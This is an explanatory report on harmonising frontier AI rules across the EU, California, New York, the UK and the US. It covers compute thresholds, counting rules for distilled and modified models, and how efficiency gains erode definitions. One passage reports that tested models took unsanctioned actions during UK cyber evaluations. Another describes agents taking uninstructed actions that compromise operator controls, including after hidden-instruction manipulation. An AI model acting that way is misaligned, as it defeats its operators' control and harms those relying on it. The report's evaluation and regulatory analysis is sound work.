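# Harmonising frontier AI standards across regulators as the technology changes

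## What regulators of frontier AI need to agree on

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and voluntary arrangements that governments apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, work through scientific problems and operate other programs. The list of frontier models changes as the technology advances. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, from developers in the United States, France and China. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, while the US federal government and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary testing agreements with developers. A developer usually sells the same model in all of these places, each of which has its own rules.

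For example, on 1 September 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. According to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, to the wider public, and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, all of them in the United States.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release but did not receive Mythos 5.1. Similar organisations in the US did, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that both companies would also withhold further models from the institute. Meanwhile, Euronews' *The EU got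 access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just gained access to the previous version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners.

Anthropic didn't break British law by doing this, because testing in the UK is voluntary. In the EU, a developer that puts a frontier model on the market has legal duties whether or not a government institute has tested the model.

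### The bodies involved

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it formally asked leading developers for details of their security practices, according to Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and could consult a 60-member scientific panel, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

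The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, CDO Magazine, 2026). Its mandate, set out on NIST's page for the renamed center, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This makes it an awkward partner for harmonisation, though the obvious one. It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that HeadTopics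 republished as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The story also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models and studies ways to reduce their risks. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee proposed giving AISI a statutory basis, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

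In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish transparency reports with risk assessments and to report incidents, and both laws protect whistleblowers. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, and the state's Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports. New York placed its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law.

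The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for industries of all kinds. They run a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies vote, but neither organization has power over developers.

### How a developer trains a model and how people use it

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed design for combining them. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, feeds in text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word (a token), and adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds use worked problems or human judgements to adjust the same numbers further. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this training, measured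 in FLOP. Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

When someone uses the finished model, the numbers don't change. The computer combines them with the question and produces an answer one token at a time. Some models first write out a long chain of reasoning, and each of its tokens also takes computation.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP) and answering takes about 2 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model writes. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A short answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take a hundred times as much. The longer answer may be far better, but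 training compute, the measure used in the laws of the EU, California and New York, is the same in both cases.

Regulators also need to agree on the difference between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. It proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the user interface. Under these definitions, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two systems sharing one model if the difference between them comes from filters around the model, but two models if it comes from extra training. A regulator needs to know which is the case to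 judge what a test of one product shows about the other.

### Four points on which rules can agree or differ

Regulators first have to agree on which models their rules cover. The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, but the two states set the threshold ten times higher than the EU does, and the Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities. A developer can therefore have the full set of EU duties for a model that neither state's law covers. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have a transition period, according to Arab48. The UK has no statutory threshold.

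Two regulators may want to know different things about the same model. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The center at NIST also looks at biological and chemical weapons. The EU requires more from providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. Providers must run evaluations, including organised attempts to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Even a good American cyber evaluation would cover only some of these requirements.

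How a test is run can matter as much as what it tests. AISI ran cyber evaluations in late July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Wright, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its built-in cyber filters switched off, took two. Anthropic later pointed out that the testers had deliberately lifted Mythos 5's safety restrictions and connected it to the internet. Those are sensible choices for finding out the worst a model can do. An institute that left the restrictions on would probably have counted fewer unsanctioned actions, and both counts would be correct.

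Test results from two institutes are hard to compare unless both disclose how they brought out the model's best performance (elicitation) and what software gave it tools and memory during the test (the harness). The US framework fell short on such disclosure because the White House announced it without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

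Regulators also need to agree on what triggers a duty. In the EU, many duties begin once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, before anyone has a test result. Others depend on an event, such as a serious incident, which regulators can define differently. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that introduced the term "SI control incident", with SI standing for "super intelligence". *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that the term covers an AI agent that takes significant uninstructed actions and so compromises its operator's controls. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it falls outside the main definition. A regulator that defined incidents by the damage they cause would count both cases. Two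 regulators could therefore agree on the facts of an event but disagree about whether the company had to report it.

### Laws, regulations, guidance, codes and standards

These definitions sit in documents of different legal force, and different people can change them.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Does it bind a developer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature | Yes | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
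| Regulation under a law | An executive body, within the power the law gives it | Yes | A US agency rule; an EU delegated act |
| Official guidance | The body that issued it | No, but it shows how that body reads the law | The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | The drafters and the authority that oversees them | No; a developer may sign it to help show compliance | The EU's general-purpose AI code of July 2025 |
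| Technical standard | A committee of the standards body | Only where a law or contract says so | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |

The word "regulation" can cause confusion because the EU and the US use it differently. In the EU, a regulation is itself a law that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act. In the US, the word usually means a rule that an agency makes under a law.

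A dispute in the United States in late 2026 over what to call AI showed how much the choice of legal instrument matters. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, which he could do alone. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explained that the order left the statutory definition of artificial intelligence unchanged and defined the new term as covering the same technologies. In November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) pointed out that the agency could issue staff guidance, but that a binding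 requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits.

Guidance and codes are usually the easiest place for two regulators to align their definitions, and also for those definitions to diverge again, because no legislature has to vote on the change. The new incident term entered US practice this way.

### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and equivalence

Regulators who want to spare developers duplicate work have three main routes.

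Harmonisation makes the rules themselves the same, or close enough that one set of evidence satisfies all of them. The EU did this with phone chargers by requiring new phones sold there to have a USB-C socket, so one cable works in every member state. For frontier AI, it would let a developer prepare one safety file and submit it everywhere.

Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own rules and accepts the other's assessments. Britain and France, for example, set their own driving tests but accept each other's licences from visiting drivers. A similar agreement for AI would have a European regulator accept British test reports and the British accept European ones. At present the British and American institutes test by consent and have no power to approve a model, so it isn't clear what the EU would be recognising.

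One side can make a finding of equivalence alone. A university, for example, can decide that a foreign school certificate is as good as the local one even if the foreign country doesn't recognise local certificates, and it can reverse that decision if the foreign exam changes. Similarly, the EU could in principle find that a transparency report written for California meets part of its own requirements.

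### Why an agreement may not last

Whichever route regulators take, an agreement reached once must survive new technology, and it must survive amendment by one party acting alone.

Maas (2023), in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, uses the term "governance misspecification" for the damage new technology can do to laws. A legal definition usually stands in for something harder to measure, and the law stops working as intended when the definition no longer matches it. His example is the US export controls of the 1990s, which set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Even so, it became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. If several countries had written the original threshold into their own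 laws, each would have had to make the same six updates at about the same time.

One party can amend a shared definition even if the technology has not changed. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions of an AI system to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, so many governments began with nearly the same words. The OECD revised its text in 2023, and the EU AI Act follows the revised version, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The US federal statute keeps the 2019 wording about "human-defined objectives". In his order, Trump also asked officials to develop a possible new federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. Congress would have to enact any new wording to change the statute, and the European text would stay as it is.

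## How each law decides which models count as frontier

US legislation is also split between the OECD's two definitions of AI. California's frontier law uses the newer one, while a frontier AI bill in the House of Representatives takes the older one from the federal statute. The difference matters little in practice, because a large language model would almost certainly meet both definitions. Whether a developer has duties depends on a narrower test of which models count as frontier.

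Lawmakers have used four kinds of criteria to decide which models count as frontier: the number of operations used in training, the model's capabilities compared with those of other models, the developer's revenue or spending, and designation of individual models by a regulator. Most laws combine at least two.

California's legislature, in instructions to state officials reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, favours definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria because developers plan their computing in advance and compute is measured as a single number. Verification is harder because a developer may not tell outsiders how much compute it used. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also notes that compute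 is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

A capability test measures something closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer can't be sure of the result until the model has been built and tested. Revenue is easy to check but doesn't measure the model itself. Lawmakers use it to spare small companies. A regulator can also designate a model that every general rule misses, though usually only after learning enough about it to act.

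### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *AI Act* covers general-purpose AI models and, within that category, distinguishes those with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test for the outer category. A model usually belongs if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow, even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less compute still belongs if it handles a wide range of tasks well. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

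A model enters the inner category under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A developer can't easily tell whether its model meets that definition, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to meet it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

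The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notification can come months before there is a model to test.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training hasn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises as the best models improve, so the developer of a new model only just above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier over time to argue that the model falls short. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

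A developer can't rebut the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as filters that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk and the developer still has to manage it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the rebuttal and end if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must then notify again if the facts change substantially.

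The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *Legal Considerations*, there are seven, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark performance and the number of users. A model could therefore qualify partly because it is widely used. The developer's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

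Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and it turns out to be as good as any in the world. The model has high-impact capabilities by definition, so on the Commission's reading the developer has the full duties from that moment. But the developer does not have to notify anyone, because only a compute threshold currently triggers notification. The Commission would probably have to find out about the model some other way and then designate it.

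### Counting the compute

A threshold is clear only if the rule for counting towards it is clear. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run and later fine-tuning.

The compute count also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. Computation used to generate data that is later discarded counts too. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. A developer that builds a model by merging or extending existing models also adds the compute that went into those models.

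Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during training. They can also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

The Commission accepts two methods of estimation. One is the 6 × N × D rule of thumb. The other starts from the hardware:

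training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

For example, 20,000 chips that could each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. That is about seven times the EU's threshold but below California's.

The estimate may be off by up to 30%, which matters only for models near the threshold. For example, a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25.

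California gives much less detail. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the two jurisdictions could get different totals for the same model. If training took 9 × 10^25 operations and generating private synthetic data took another 2 × 10^25, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that the total is 9 × 10^25 and that the law therefore doesn't cover the model. A smaller difference is that California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU Act mentions only floating-point operations.

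### California's two tiers

SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is. The definition does not let developers argue that a model above this threshold should be exempt, or let regulators designate a model below it.

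The law also defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Both kinds of developer must publish a basic transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

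Only the large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, add summaries of their risk assessments to their transparency reports, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no such revenue threshold, so they apply even to a start-up with no income as soon as its model qualifies.

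The California legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

California's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by the Biden administration, issued when no model on the market had crossed it, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. SB 53 has no equivalent, and a biology model that can't produce language would probably fall outside the EU's general-purpose category too.

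Maldonado explains that New York's RAISE Act used a compute threshold similar to California's but, unlike California's law, originally set a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The cost minimum would have mattered more each year, because computing tends to get cheaper and a model of the same size could eventually have fallen below it. Removing the coverage of distilled models had a more immediate effect, because small models that imitate large ones are common.

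Illinois's SB 315 defines a frontier model the same way California's law does. California, New York and Illinois still differ in what they require of developers. For instance, New York and Illinois generally require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the 10^26 line and changes the way it sorts companies. It measures both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

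- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, and would also have to undergo outside assessment.

The bill and SB 53 would therefore classify different companies as large. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training is large under the bill but not under SB 53. The reverse is true of an established software company with $600 million in annual revenue that trains one frontier model and spends $400 million on AI. The bill's approach seems better suited to an industry in which companies spend heavily long before they earn much. But it requires regulators to work out which costs count as AI development, which is harder than checking revenue.

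The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, would not have counted any company with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. The lowest tier in Obernolte's July bill has no revenue test.

An executive order of June 2026 uses its own category, "covered frontier models". It set up a voluntary framework for developers to share these models with the government before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment.

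The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of a frontier model. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, ties safety duties to cumulative training compute, like the EU and US laws, but leaves the threshold to be set by presidential decree. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model.

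### The capability clause in SB 1047

California's legislature once tried to include capability in the threshold, in SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model above that threshold in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

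This was meant to keep the law from going out of date. If better methods let a developer reach the same performance with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, the model would still have been covered. SB 1047 fixed its capability threshold at the 2024 level, so it would have covered more models each year, including cheap ones far behind the frontier. The EU's definition also refers to capability, but its threshold rises with the best models. A lawmaker who thinks a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself should prefer the fixed threshold, and one who mainly worries about capabilities that nobody has dealt with before should prefer the moving one.

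The clause would have been awkward to apply. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 operations, so a developer in 2024 would have had to compare its model with a kind that nobody could yet buy or test. The clause also still referred to the quantity of compute, so a lawyer for a company with a very capable distilled model could have argued that nobody would expect such performance from so little computation.

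After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the capability clause had widened the bill by providing an alternative to the compute threshold, while the cost requirement narrowed it by adding a condition. SB 53, the law that California eventually passed, has neither provision.

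| Law or bill | Training compute | Capability | Developer's size | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, a rebuttable presumption | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No effect on systemic-risk status | By the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| New York RAISE Act (since March 2026) and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Revenue matters only for "large" developers | As in California |
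| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | None in the definitions |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version (never law) | Above 10^26 operations | Or expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | No test in the model definition | None in the definition |
| United Kingdom | No statutory test | No statutory test | No statutory test | No statutory power |

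### Four models in the EU and California

Four hypothetical language models illustrate how widely the EU and California can differ on which models count as frontier. All four are general-purpose, and their developers offer them in both places.

The first model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is four times the EU threshold, so the Commission presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties unless it can show that the model is well behind the best models. California does not count the same model as a frontier model, so the developer has no duties for it under SB 53.

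Suppose a company with $100 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU treats it like any other provider of a model with systemic risk. In California, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a risk framework. If a parent company with $2 billion in revenue controls it, the parent's revenue counts and it becomes a large frontier developer.

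Distillation is more complicated. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and another company uses it to write 2 trillion tokens of private training text for a new model with 50 billion parameters. By the rules of thumb, writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the new model takes about 6 × 10^23. In the EU, the company counts both but not the 3 × 10^26 used to train the larger model. The total is about 4.6 × 10^24, so there is no presumption.

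If the company instead has the large model generate 5 trillion tokens and keeps only the best 2 trillion, generating them all takes 10^25 FLOP. That brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 and puts the small model over the threshold, although its own training took the same amount of computation as before. The EU's rule on discarded data can therefore decide whether a model crosses the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model if it fell below the threshold but performed like a frontier one.

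Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. In its discussion of the broader general-purpose category, DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells companies to take the original model's compute into account for distilled versions. That advice is hard to reconcile with the guidelines if applied to the 10^25 threshold, because they list the original model's training among the things a developer need not count.

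The law firm may still be right when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats whatever a provider develops from its own large training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation when it explains why models are hard to tell apart. If a company distils a model it trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the small version may therefore share the large one's status, while a competitor's identical small model would be assessed on its own.

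California's definition doesn't mention distillation, so the natural reading is that the small model is a new one and only its own compute counts, which is far below 10^26. The argument that distilling is a "material modification" of the large model, which would bring in the large model's compute, seems a stretch because the small model's parameters are entirely new. New York's original text might well have covered the distilled model.

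Two companies train the last model. The first uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second, independent company then trains it further with 4 × 10^25. In the EU, the first company already has a model with systemic risk. The second becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training took more than a third of the original compute. It did, since a third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25. The Commission presumes that the modified model is also in the systemic-risk category because the original was. If the second company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, it would compare its own compute with a third of the 10^25 threshold instead and reach the same result.

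The total is 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so in California the modified model appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, and neither company has. On the plain wording, the model would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a transparency report. If the first company had done all the training, it would have been covered. The Attorney General might argue that the second company takes over the original compute along with the model, but the words "the person has used" make that argument difficult.

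The FRONTIER Act bill leaves out those words. It refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without specifying whose. That gives a federal regulator more room to treat the second company as the developer.

The EU's one-third rule may miss significant modifications. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark, and DLA Piper reports seeing institutions materially change a model's capabilities with far less compute. The Commission calls the fraction only indicative, so it could still treat a smaller modification as significant, but a company that relied on the fraction would have had little warning.

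## How changes in AI methods make a definition miss its target

The EU's one-third rule can miss a modification that greatly improves a model with little extra compute, and the main thresholds have a similar weakness. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can miss models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover when they chose the number.

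In October 2025 the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published six studies on how to identify the models that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI should cover. The studies present the views of outside experts, not the Commission's position.

### Estimating training compute

As a rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the next token, or 2N operations. It then does about twice as many, 4N, to work out how to adjust the parameters. This adds up to about 6N operations per token.

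*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the JRC studies, applies the rule to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gets 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 7% more.

N includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Some models contain many "experts" but use only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the EU threshold. If it used all of its parameters for every token, it would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

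The hardware method counts all the computation the chips did, whatever the training method, but can't separate one technique from another. Average utilisation, one of its inputs, usually lies between 20% and 60%, so an outsider who knows every other input could still be wrong by a factor of three. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts either method but allows an error of only 30%. Developers have better data about their own training runs than outsiders do, but two honest developers with identical models could still fall on different sides of a threshold.

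Developers often publish neither set of figures. In those cases, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested the method on models of known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold, but the method put it above the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation used for each answer also raises their scores.

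### Why compute tracked capability

Compute became a popular measure because of scaling laws, which describe how models' errors in predicting the next token fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in data on 231 language models. For years nearly all training compute went into pre-training, the stage where models learn to predict the next token, so a model's total FLOP was a fair guide to its general ability.

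Compute has always been a better guide to a model's average performance across many benchmarks than to its performance on a single task, which it doesn't reliably forecast. That matters to a regulator mainly worried about models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Efficiency gains and two ways to update a threshold

Better data, designs and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes 10^25/g^t after t years.

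A regulator that wants to keep covering that capability has to lower the threshold at the same pace, while one that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it as their training runs grow. The table shows what happens if both start from the EU's current threshold.

| Years later | Same capability, g = 3 | Same capability, g = 6 | Leading models only, if their compute grows fivefold a year |
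|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two thresholds are about 3,400 times apart if g is 3 and 27,000 times apart if g is 6. If g is 6, the lower threshold also falls below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. Each regulator has updated correctly for its own aim, so two regulators who share a threshold today will move it in opposite directions unless they also agree on what it should cover.

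The EU Act's moving definition suggests raising the threshold over time. The clause that California's legislature dropped from SB 1047 used a fixed 2024 level, which suggests the opposite. SB 53, California's current law, could support either approach. It covers "frontier" models, which favours raising the threshold, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and a model that could help cause one could still do so after better models appear.

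Erben and colleagues favour covering the leading models, ideally the top 10 to 20, and suggest raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They give two further reasons for raising thresholds over time: a regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and society may adapt to a capability, for example by using AI to defend against attacks. They regard lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would bring in old models. A 2023 model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be above a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23, even if it were much weaker than a new model trained with the same compute. To exclude such models, the law would need a further condition, such as a date of development.

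All of these growth rates are uncertain, and the values of 3 and 6 for g are only illustrations. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring efficiency gains at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. With fourfold annual growth, the threshold for leading models would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years, about half the figure in the table.

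The right threshold also depends on whether "leading" means the largest models or the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives fivefold annual growth for the largest training runs. But most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 55% a year. Over three years, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to 1.25 × 10^27 at the first rate and to no more than 3.7 × 10^25 at the second. Two regulators who both wanted to cover only the leading models could therefore end up with thresholds more than 30 times apart.

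### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch has identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the total is now almost certainly higher. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. Several others, including o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

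Second-hand counts of models above the EU threshold in 2026 differ. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the number rose from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May, and suggested that new releases or revised estimates could explain the change. New releases can't be the main explanation, because Epoch's list of models up to mid-2025 already had 33 entries.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It forecast 235 by 2030, with scenarios from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The JRC study's forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to help a regulator decide how many staff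 to hire.

A regulator's count could differ from all of these. Epoch's forecast includes only notable models and counts each large training run once. For example, it counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that treated some modified versions as new models would cover more models.

The EU threshold already covers many more models than the seven Sexton counted at the frontier in May 2026. If the forecasts are roughly right, California's threshold will too, unless the legislature raises it.

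### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Since about September 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Until then, according to Epoch, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. The new techniques let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to train further. Epoch stresses that the factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

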